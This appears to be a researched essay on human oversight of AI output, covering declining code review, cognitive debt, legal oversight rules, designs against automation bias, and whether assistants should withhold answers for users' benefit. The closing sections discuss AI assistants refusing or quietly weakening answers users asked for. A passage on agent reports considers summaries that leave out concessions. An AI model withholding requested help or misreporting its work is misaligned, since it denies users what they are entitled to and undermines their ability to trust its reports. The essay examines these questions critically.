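In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and found that the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of the increase would have happened without AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%.

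The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

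The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work mainly by approving more of them without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted a change, undoing it after it had joined the main code, did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Someone who favours autonomy for agents could reasonably conclude that much of the lost review had been doing little good.

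But someone has to notice that a change was bad before reverting it, and people were reading less of the code. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't capture how easy the software will be to maintain. They regard the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Supporters of human involvement mostly expect a slower decline, in which the software works for a year or two and then breaks in a way nobody on the team can explain.

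### Losing track of the software

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist, saw a small version of this in a course where student teams were building products quickly. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make progress because simple changes kept breaking other parts of the product. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

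Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this loss of a team's shared understanding "cognitive debt". A developer who writes code by hand has to work out what it should do, and so builds at least a partial picture of the system, but one who accepts an agent's code can skip that effort. The code passes its tests, so nothing seems wrong, and the next change adds to what the team doesn't know. The team notices the gap only when someone makes a change and gets an unexpected result.

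Storey thinks no one person has to understand everything, as long as the team collectively does. She recommends that developers regularly explain to one another code they did not write, and that teams sometimes have an agent rebuild a feature to learn how it works. She also warns against leaving explanations to AI, because a team may then have excellent documentation that nobody has absorbed.

Storey's article is an argument with one classroom example. Student teams got into similar trouble long before AI, and she accepts that AI mainly speeds up an old problem. A good objection is that a team may need less understanding than it used to, because an agent can read the whole program and answer questions about it in seconds. But this works better for questions about what the code does than for questions about why. If nobody recorded that a customer had asked for an odd rule, neither a person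 nor an agent can recover the reason from the code. Storey calls these missing reasons "intent debt", and writing them down at the time is probably the easiest of her remedies.

Developers of AI systems report similar losses. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who said that on some days everything breaks and they have no idea why. Bodkin and colleagues also found that people working on leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. This could also be because the code was better or wordier, so it is only weak evidence that people understand the code less.

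They propose "comprehension audits". An independent auditor would select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, they would need to understand its design and how it behaves, but not the inner workings of AI models that nobody in the field can yet explain. If they failed, work on that part would stop until they had fixed the problem.

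The proposed audit tests understanding directly, whereas an approval shows only that someone clicked. It might also change behaviour before it takes place, since people check automated advice more when they feel accountable for the decision. But nobody has yet shown that teams that pass catch more errors than teams that fail, and people could prepare for the audit and forget the material afterwards.

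### Blame without control

Governments have relied on human checks for longer than software companies have. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms, such as programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required of them.

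Officials have both followed bad advice from algorithms and overruled good advice. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which many policies recommend, sometimes made people trust the algorithm more when it was wrong.

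Green also sees a contradiction in asking people to overrule an algorithm regularly. If officials distrust it that much, they should improve it or stop using it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then needs to be good enough to justify those changes.

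His clearest example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigation had been careless, but the officers had not chosen the system. A software company could do much the same to a junior developer. If she has to approve 200 commands a day and one of them deletes a customer's records, the log will show her approval but not the name of the manager who set up the process.

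This is a strong argument against nominal checks, but a weaker one for letting agents act alone. Green also opposes leaving decisions to algorithms. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before they start. His evidence also concerns predictions about people, which are hard for anyone to assess. A developer who reads a command to delete a database can tell it is dangerous, so her main difficulty is paying attention. Even with predictions, people sometimes do well. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania corrected many of an algorithm's errors.

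### What Article 14 asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to screen job applications. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

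For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone, but the pairs worked together. Two people who can't see each other's answers may be less likely to make the same mistake.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The rules probably won't cover many everyday agents, such as the one that negotiates the applicant's contract, though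 they may cover the system that screened her CVs.

Awareness is also a modest requirement. Wrong advice still misled Skitka's students and the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial even after they had been trained. Bodkin and colleagues add that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much an overseer has to understand. An employer could find out whether its overseers are really checking by planting a few errors each month and counting how many they catch, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

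## Designs that keep people thinking, and what they cost

Teaching people about automation bias has not reliably protected them from it. Designers have therefore tried changing the assistant so that people think before they accept its answer or can check it more easily. Some of these designs work in experiments, but most take extra time, and a design can improve a decision without teaching the user anything.

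### One question, five replies

The applicant asks whether the twelve-month ban in her contract is fair. An ordinary assistant tells her that it isn't, gives a few reasons and offers to write to the employer. Other designs would change the reply:

- An assistant that asks for her own answer first wants to know whether she would sign the clause as it stands, and which words bother her. She replies that a year seems long. Only then does it give its view and mention that the contract never defines "competitor".
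- An assistant that gives a checkable explanation calls the clause unfair and quotes the sentence that contains the ban. It links to the line on the government page that sets six months as the legal limit. She can confirm both in a couple of minutes.
- An assistant that sets out evidence for each option lists signing, asking for a shorter ban and turning down the job. It gives points for and against each, such as the risk that asking will delay an offer she needs this month. It doesn't recommend any of them.
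- An assistant that challenges her draft waits until she has written her own email asking the employer to delete the ban. It points out that the email doesn't say what she would accept instead, and leaves the rewriting to her.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors may work through a checklist or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient to remove three times in four.

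Some people saw the suggestion and a short explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. One required people to answer before they saw the suggestion and then let them change their answer, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third hid it until they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
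| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Forcing did not significantly improve accuracy across all the questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the 19-point gain on those questions would by itself have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people got about 67% of questions right with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the advice at once. They seem to have become warier of good advice as well as bad. If these effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy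 by two or three points.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. The stronger evidence of a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose the design its users said they preferred could easily pick the one that left them most exposed to mistakes.

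Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people high in need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking) more than people low in it. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler task of choosing the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

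Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that an initial answer protects people only if they have some basis for it. The applicant can say which clause worries her, but if she has to guess the legal limit, she will probably abandon her guess when the assistant gives a different answer.

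### Hints and questions in place of solutions

Other designs help users find the answer themselves. In the Turkish trial and the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who got hints did about as well afterwards as people who had worked without AI.

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) compared hints with other kinds of feedback. They recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for the fencing around a field beside a river. Everyone practised on three similar problems. After each attempt, one group received the correct equation alone, another received the equation with a standard explanation, and a third received that explanation plus an AI's account of their mistake. A fourth group talked to an AI tutor that asked questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies.

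One problem involved 500 feet of fencing around a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needed no fence. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant removed an entire side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant reached the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

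The tutor led people to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors. On a test immediately afterwards, its users scored 9 percentage points higher on harder versions of the practised problems than people who had received explanations. The difference, about 0.24 standard deviations, was only just significant (p = 0.048). The tutor's users did no better on the two questions that went beyond what they had practised.

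Practice took 13.3 minutes with the tutor and about 7 minutes without it. Asher and colleagues had predicted that people would find the tutoring more of a burden, but participants found it less frustrating and more interesting than explanations. Forcing people to work may annoy them less when the work ends in success. However, the other groups could have done two or three more problems in the extra six minutes, and that might have helped them just as much.

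Schools have had more trouble getting students to use such tutors. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Some classes for students who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students instead of giving answers. These students' scores rose 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of students who kept their usual lessons and software. Practice on Khan Academy without AI seems to produce similar gains.

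Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The tutor in the fencing experiment started a conversation after every attempt, whereas students had to open Khanmigo themselves for most of the Tennessee trial. Khan Academy has since redesigned it to start automatically.

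AI companies have also built modes that teach instead of answering. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning feature in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms planned lessons around it, and students worked in pairs. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Students asked for direct answers in only 5% of conversations, perhaps because a teacher was running the lesson.

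Stronger students gained more. The reported relationship implies a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. The worry, as with cognitive forcing, is that the people who least need help may benefit most from a design that demands more thought.

ChatGPT has a similar feature called study mode. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a trial with more than 300 college students. Those offered study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used Google and YouTube without AI. There was no clear difference on a neuroscience exam, though technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

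Google and OpenAI tested their own products, although Google hired an outside firm to write and run its exams. More importantly, neither company compared its teaching mode with the same AI giving ordinary answers, and the Tennessee trial didn't do this for Khanmigo either. The results therefore don't show that withholding answers caused the gains. The Turkish trial did make that comparison, so it remains better evidence on this point despite its short sessions.

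Students who get frustrated or bored with a teaching mode can also switch to ordinary ChatGPT at any time, as *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* (2025) points out. Its writer asked for help with the word "synecdoche" and got a series of questions and then a quiz, with no time to reply. In the trial across 19 universities, Li and colleagues found no detectable change in students' ratings of their courses, so teaching tools need not make students like their courses much less. But one instructor changed the instructions several times and still couldn't stop the AI from answering the discussion questions.

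Teaching people how to use an assistant is easier than redesigning it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews two attempts. Franco and colleagues gave some of 572 students brief written advice on learning with ChatGPT before a session on Esperanto, and those students did no better on the test than students without AI. Gan and colleagues had 95 undergraduates study construction engineering. Those who followed a structured way of prompting an AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, while those who used the AI without guidance gained almost nothing. The second effect is large, but the trial was small, and the two studies taught very different subjects.

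### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more persuasive, even though they are supposed to reveal its mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with a language model more often when it explained its answers, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the model gave an explanation but no sources, people answered 78.2% of questions correctly if the model was right and 17.2% if it was wrong.

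Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign of competence. People in the fencing experiment likewise rated explanations as more helpful than the correct answer alone, although explanations didn't reliably improve their scores. Tailoring explanations to each person's mistake made no clear difference.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that in most tasks this is hard whatever the explanation. A completed crossword is easy to verify because the letters have to fit, but no list of reasons can confirm a forecast that an applicant will regret taking a job.

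Whether people check an AI's advice depends on the effort involved. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five studies of this, in which 731 people tried to solve a maze with a simulated AI's help. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people followed wrong advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, the explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the maze alone.

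Under the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, a good explanation can help by reducing c, the cost of checking. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and a check catches half its errors, a check is worth up to 5% of what a mistake would cost. If a mistake about the legal limit would cost the applicant $200, a check is worth up to $10, or 20 minutes of her time at $30 an hour. She won't spend an hour researching the law, but she has good reason to spend two minutes following a link to the right paragraph.

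Hiding part of a solution can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the complete solution. This is probably because people can find a faulty step only if they can see it. However, even a complete explanation won't reveal what the assistant left out.

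### A warning for each case

Checking every answer takes a lot of effort, so some systems are designed to show people which answers need checking. In the meal experiment, some of the people who saw the AI's advice immediately also saw its confidence whenever that confidence was low. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only an explanation.

A more elaborate signal has worked better with doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues found in their first trial that planted errors misled doctors who had trained in AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they tested a remedy with 72 doctors who had similar training. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

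Half the doctors received a two-part nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. One part showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy score and a traffic light, based on average ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other doctors, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The reviewers who marked their work didn't know which doctors had received the nudge.

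This is some of the best evidence for any of these designs, because the participants were professionals working on problems from their own field. The design takes little of the doctor's time, since a glance at a coloured light takes a second or two. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on each, but the combined score doesn't show whether it did. Because the doctors received both parts together, the trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

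The benefit also depends on how accurate the warnings are. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a light turns red for 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and green for the rest. Out of 100 answers, the light turns red for 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. A user who checks only those 17 answers could still catch most of the errors. The other 2 errors get a green light, which may make her less likely to notice them than if there were no light.

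A light like this is also advice from a machine, so people can rely on it too much. It will work worst when the models that produce the ratings make the same mistake as the assistant. For example, if three models have all learned an outdated legal limit, they will rate the assistant's answer as correct when it gives that limit.

### Evidence for each option

An assistant could also lay out the evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the user. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this "evaluative AI". He argues that people making difficult decisions want to test the options they are considering, and that a system that starts with a recommendation draws their attention to that one option.

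Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose a design in which several AI models disagree openly and one acts as devil's advocate. The user has to judge between them instead of accepting a single fluent conclusion. The researchers warn that models of the same kind tend to agree even when they are wrong, so a debate between them might look more thorough than it is.

Their paper argues for the design but doesn't test it on users. It distinguishes useful friction, such as a well-chosen disagreement, from friction that only annoys people, such as clutter or delay. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but people can think during a delay, even if most software delays are just irritating. Buçinca's 30-second delay was not significantly worse than asking people for their own answer first.

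Presenting evidence for each option suits the applicant's decision about whether to sign, because that depends on how much she wants the job. It suits factual questions less well. If the assistant can determine that the legal limit is six months, listing points in favour of twelve would waste her time and might make her think the question was open. Without a recommendation, she also loses the benefit of following an adviser whose judgement is better than hers.

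The drawback is mainly that users have more to read and think about. Three options with two points for and two against each make twelve points to weigh, where an ordinary assistant would have given one sentence. People who know the subject, or whose values settle the question, should benefit most. Someone who can't tell a strong point from a weak one may just count them, so the assistant has a good deal of influence over their choice when it selects which points to list.

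### Challenges to a draft

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, has argued that AI should challenge people's work as well as carry out their requests. He calls these challenges "provocations". The user drafts an email or analysis, and the assistant then raises a counterargument, points to a gap or asks what she has assumed. She still gets practice at writing, and the assistant's opinion can't anchor her first attempt because she sees it only afterwards.

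Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, but had people question the AI's work instead of their own. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of a productivity app. For each task, an AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

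Before giving their final verdict on an AI's plan, some people chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed. Others picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group accepted flawed work less often than the "what if" group, but neither differed significantly from the control group. People still found the "what if" question more helpful, which is another sign that users can't easily tell which designs work.

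A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, people asked about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly. But it also showed higher accuracy on tasks with planted errors, where the raw scores were lower, so somebody may have coded right and wrong answers in reverse. If so, asking about assumptions worked better than asking nothing, but for now the experiment is weak evidence that such questions help.

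The questions did not increase the mental effort people reported for the tasks. Challenges to a person's own draft might take more effort, because she has to write the draft first and then deal with objections, some of them bad. An applicant who accepts a mistaken objection makes a commission error, just like one who accepts a mistaken answer. Challenges are most useful to people who can already produce a reasonable draft and tell which criticisms deserve a reply.

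### Plans and summaries for agents

A plan lets people correct an agent before it acts. The applicant's agent might propose to accept the twelve-month ban if the employer raises her salary by 5%. She can then see that it has assumed she cares more about money than about where she works next, and she can change one line instead of undoing a negotiation. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code's users reject far more plans than requests to approve single actions.

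Ghosh and colleagues' experiment suggests that a plan alone isn't enough, because people accept plausible plans much as they accept plausible answers. Letting people edit the plan may help. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which a system broke data analysis into subgoals and assumptions that people could change, which made them better at verifying and steering its work. A missing step will still be hard to notice, so it makes sense for the applicant to write down her own requirements before she reads the agent's plan.

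Agreeing a plan takes a few minutes at the start, and later events can make it out of date. The plan should therefore list the points at which the agent must check with her, for instance before it gives up any of her requirements.

When an agent reports on finished work, a summary such as "negotiated improved terms" gives the user nothing to check. A better report lists every commitment the agent made, quotes the sentence in which it made each one, and links to the email. The user can confirm five commitments in five minutes, whereas reading forty emails might take over an hour. This applies Fok's argument about explanations to agents' reports, and it still needs its own experiments.

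Such a summary makes false statements easy to find, but omissions are still hard to spot. If the agent conceded something in one of the forty emails and left it out of the summary, reading five emails at random would uncover it only one time in eight. Ordinary software could do better by searching all the emails for sums of money, dates and words such as "agree", and listing any that the summary doesn't mention. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's view of what mattered.

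### How the designs wear out

People learn to get past friction with as little thought as possible. If the applicant has to type her own answer before every reply, she may be typing "not sure" each time by the second week. Many students in Tennessee gave Khanmigo answers of one or two words. The testers who approved commands for Claude Code also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Designers can reduce the problem by interrupting people only for important decisions, as with approving an agent's actions.

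Warnings can lose their effect even if they stay equally accurate. With the traffic light described earlier, nearly half the red lights mark real errors when the assistant is right 90% of the time. If the assistant improves to 99%, then in every hundred answers the light will flag 0.8 wrong ones and 9.9 right ones. Only about 7% of red lights will mark real errors, and a user who has checked a dozen without finding one has good reason to stop checking. The warnings therefore have to become more accurate as the assistant does.

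The experiments were also short. Buçinca's participants spent about 15 minutes on the task, and Asher's about 20. A prompt may make people think partly because it is new. To test this, researchers would have to leave a design in place for months, plant occasional errors, and compare how many errors people catch in the first week and in the twentieth.

### Better decisions and lasting ability

Some of these studies, including the meal experiment with cognitive forcing and the one with the doctors' traffic lights, measured decisions made with AI. Others measured what people could do afterwards without it. Those studies mainly tested tutors and teaching modes, and they show that people can build a skill with AI. None of the experiments tested whether a design preserves a skill that an expert already has, which was Bainbridge's concern.

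A design could easily help people avoid mistakes without building their own skills, or do the reverse. A doctor with an accurate traffic-light warning system may make fewer mistakes for years but get less practice at spotting them, which would leave her worse off if the system failed. A tutor that teaches an applicant to read contracts may do little to help her notice, when she is in a hurry, that an assistant has given her the wrong legal limit.

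Asking users for their own answer first is the most promising way to do both, because they practise and then see how their answer compares with the assistant's. But the comparison helps them learn only when the assistant is right. Researchers could test this design fairly easily by having users work unaided at the end of a forcing experiment and again a month later.

| Design | Evidence | Cost | Suitable use |
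|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first, delayed advice or advice on request | People followed wrong advice less often, with no overall gain (Buçinca and colleagues); three such designs failed in a later test | Up to half a minute or more per decision; people find it more complex | Important decisions by people who know the subject, with an AI that is often wrong |
| Hints and questions | Higher scores on practised skills (Asher and colleagues); small gains where students had to seek help (Oreopoulos and Low) | Nearly twice the practice time in one experiment; users can switch it off | Learning a skill |
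| Explanations | Often raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike; help when checking is easy (Vasconcelos) | Reading time; false reassurance | Answers that a source or a visible step can confirm |
| Confidence signals for each case | Doctors' scores rose by 7.6 points (Qazi and colleagues) | Little user time; extra models to run; errors that get a green light | Many similar cases, with warnings of known accuracy |
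| Evidence for each option | Mainly argument (Xu and colleagues) | More reading; no recommendation to fall back on | Choices that depend on the user's own values |
| Challenges to a draft | One kind of question beat another, but not clearly the control (Ghosh and colleagues) | Writing the draft; dealing with bad objections | Work the user can already do reasonably well |
| Shared plans and checkable summaries | Little direct evidence; editable steps helped in data analysis | A few minutes before and after the task | Long tasks for agents, especially with actions that are hard to undo |

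## Whether an assistant should hold back help for the user's own good

Experiments can show that people learn more from hints than from answers, but not whether the applicant should get a hint when she has asked for an answer. Two people could accept every result on tutors and forcing designs and still disagree about this because they have different views on who should decide what she learns.

### What counts as holding back

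Philosophers define paternalism as interfering with a person's choice for her own benefit and without her consent. An assistant that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is protecting other people, so its refusal isn't paternalistic. An assistant that answers a question and adds a warning isn't holding anything back. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought a bystander with no time to warn the man may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge is risky and still wants to cross, Mill thought others should warn him but not stop him.

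An assistant can hold back to different degrees. It might offer the applicant a hint and tell her that the full answer is one click away, which delays her by a second or two. It might refuse to answer until she has tried. Or it might give a less complete answer than it could, without telling her, so that she does the rest herself. This last approach is the hardest to defend, because she can't object to something she doesn't know about. She may also assume the answer is the assistant's best and rely on it when deciding to sign the contract.

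### Reasons to hold back

Liu and colleagues found that people did worse on their own after a chatbot had given them answers. They argue that AI should follow the example of good mentors, who know when not to help. The comparison works best for people who have come to learn, such as a student who has asked a mentor to help her become a programmer. Someone who asks a colleague for one line of code hasn't asked to be taught, and would be surprised if the colleague started teaching her.

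Another reason is that people want different things at different times. On a Sunday the applicant would say that she wants to be able to read a contract herself, but on Thursday night, with a reply due on Friday, she wants the answer. She may face the Thursday choice forty times a year, and each time she gives up too little skill to notice. Some people handle this kind of problem by paying someone, such as a personal trainer, to be strict with them. But the Sunday preference isn't obviously the one to respect. She doesn't have to do the work on Sunday, and many people wish they had learned a skill, such as playing the piano, without wanting to practise it.

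Society may also lose if everyone stops checking assistants' answers. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant about bans like hers, and it gives all of them the same outdated legal limit. If 1% check the answer and a tenth of those report the mistake, the developer receives 100 reports. If only one person in 100,000 checks, the developer will probably receive none. Each person's checking benefits everyone else too, but only she spends time and effort on it, so people will tend to check too little.

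This is a real problem, but it has little to do with the applicant's own good. An assistant that slows her down to keep the public in practice asks her to perform a public service, and it would be cheaper to pay a few lawyers to test its answers. It is also hard to know when to act. In an international report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. A slow loss of skill would be a good example, since the people who still had the skill might retire before anyone measured the loss.

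### Reasons to answer

Adults regularly decide what to learn and, more often, what not to learn. The applicant may have no more interest in understanding contract law than plumbing. If the assistant makes her spend an hour on the clause, she loses time she could have used to prepare for the job. To tell her that she has chosen badly, the assistant would need some view about which of her abilities matter most.

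The assistant also has very little information about her. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", including what the user intends to do with the answer. A request to explain a clause could come from a law student revising for an exam, a solicitor saving time or a father helping his daughter. The assistant may have only one line of text to go on, whereas a human mentor has watched the student work for months.

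Extra steps burden some users more than others. Five minutes matter more to a nurse on a ten-minute break than to someone with a free evening. A person with dyslexia, or one writing in her second language, may know exactly what she thinks of the clause and still need much longer than others to type it. An assistant may have removed that disadvantage, and the extra step would bring it back. Some of the more demanding designs also seem to help strong learners most, so requiring them for everyone could place the greatest burden on those who benefit least.

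A final objection is that users who dislike a demanding assistant can switch to another in seconds. The people who most want finished answers will probably leave first, so those who remain would be the ones who needed the least protection. This objection is weaker where a school or employer chooses the tool. It also doesn't account for the many people who never change a setting, whose amount of practice will depend largely on the default.

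Together these objections make a strong case against refusing to answer adults who plainly ask for an answer, but a much weaker one against offering to work through the problem with them and accepting "no".

### Asking, guessing and letting people choose

The assistant could ask whether the applicant wants to work through the clause or just have the answer, or it could guess from context. A question numbered 4(b) looks like homework, but it might come from a teacher writing the answer key.

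This example uses invented numbers to compare the policies. One request in ten comes from someone who would benefit from practice, which is worth 20 minutes to her after subtracting the time it takes. Everyone else loses 5 minutes if the assistant holds back. If the assistant asks a question, the user takes 10 seconds to answer it. If the assistant guesses, it recognises 80% of the people who would benefit and wrongly picks out 10% of the others. The table shows the average gain or loss per request, in minutes, compared with always answering.

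| Policy | If 1 request in 10 is practice | If 1 request in 100 is practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back from everyone | −2.50 | −4.75 |
| Guess, and hold back without asking | +1.15 | −0.34 |
| Ask everyone | +1.83 | +0.03 |
| Guess, then ask only those who seem to be practising | +1.57 | +0.14 |

Asking users whether they are learning works better than acting on a guess, because an unnecessary question wastes 10 seconds, while wrongly withholding help wastes 5 minutes. When few users are practising, asking everyone achieves almost nothing, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask only when something in the request suggests that the person is learning.

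The calculation assumes that people answer the question in their own long-term interest. But on Thursday night the applicant will say she just wants the answer, whether or not she will be glad of it later. The calculation also counts a student's minute and a tired nurse's minute as equal, and people who care about fairness may reject that.

Opt-in modes, such as ChatGPT's study mode, avoid guessing what a user wants, but the people who turn on a mode that makes them think probably already like thinking. A default that users can change reaches more people. OpenAI distinguishes defaults that a model can adjust based on a user's implied preferences from defaults that change only when someone explicitly asks. A school could make coaching a default of the second kind, so that a student would at least have to say that she wanted the answer. For the general public, answering and offering to explain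 seems the better default.

### The rules for Claude and GPT

The two companies have published documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is addressed mainly to Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its standard for dependence is: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, a user may need some code without wanting to learn how to produce it, so Claude can just write it. This changes if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

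Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. It regards moralising as disrespectful and excessive caution as a real drawback. These passages support answering the applicant. The reference to reasonable inference leaves some room to hold back, but Anthropic doesn't specify how strong the grounds must be.

OpenAI's rules have changed more. Its *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant a tool and aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That goes further than respecting autonomy, which an assistant could do by spending five years doing whatever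 the applicant asked, even as her ability to understand a contract declined. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision more broadly, saying that models now take more consequential actions and need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

The new text also warns models against going too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage saying that a model wastes its abilities if it follows instructions only literally, but risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that she might regret it and help her think it through, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

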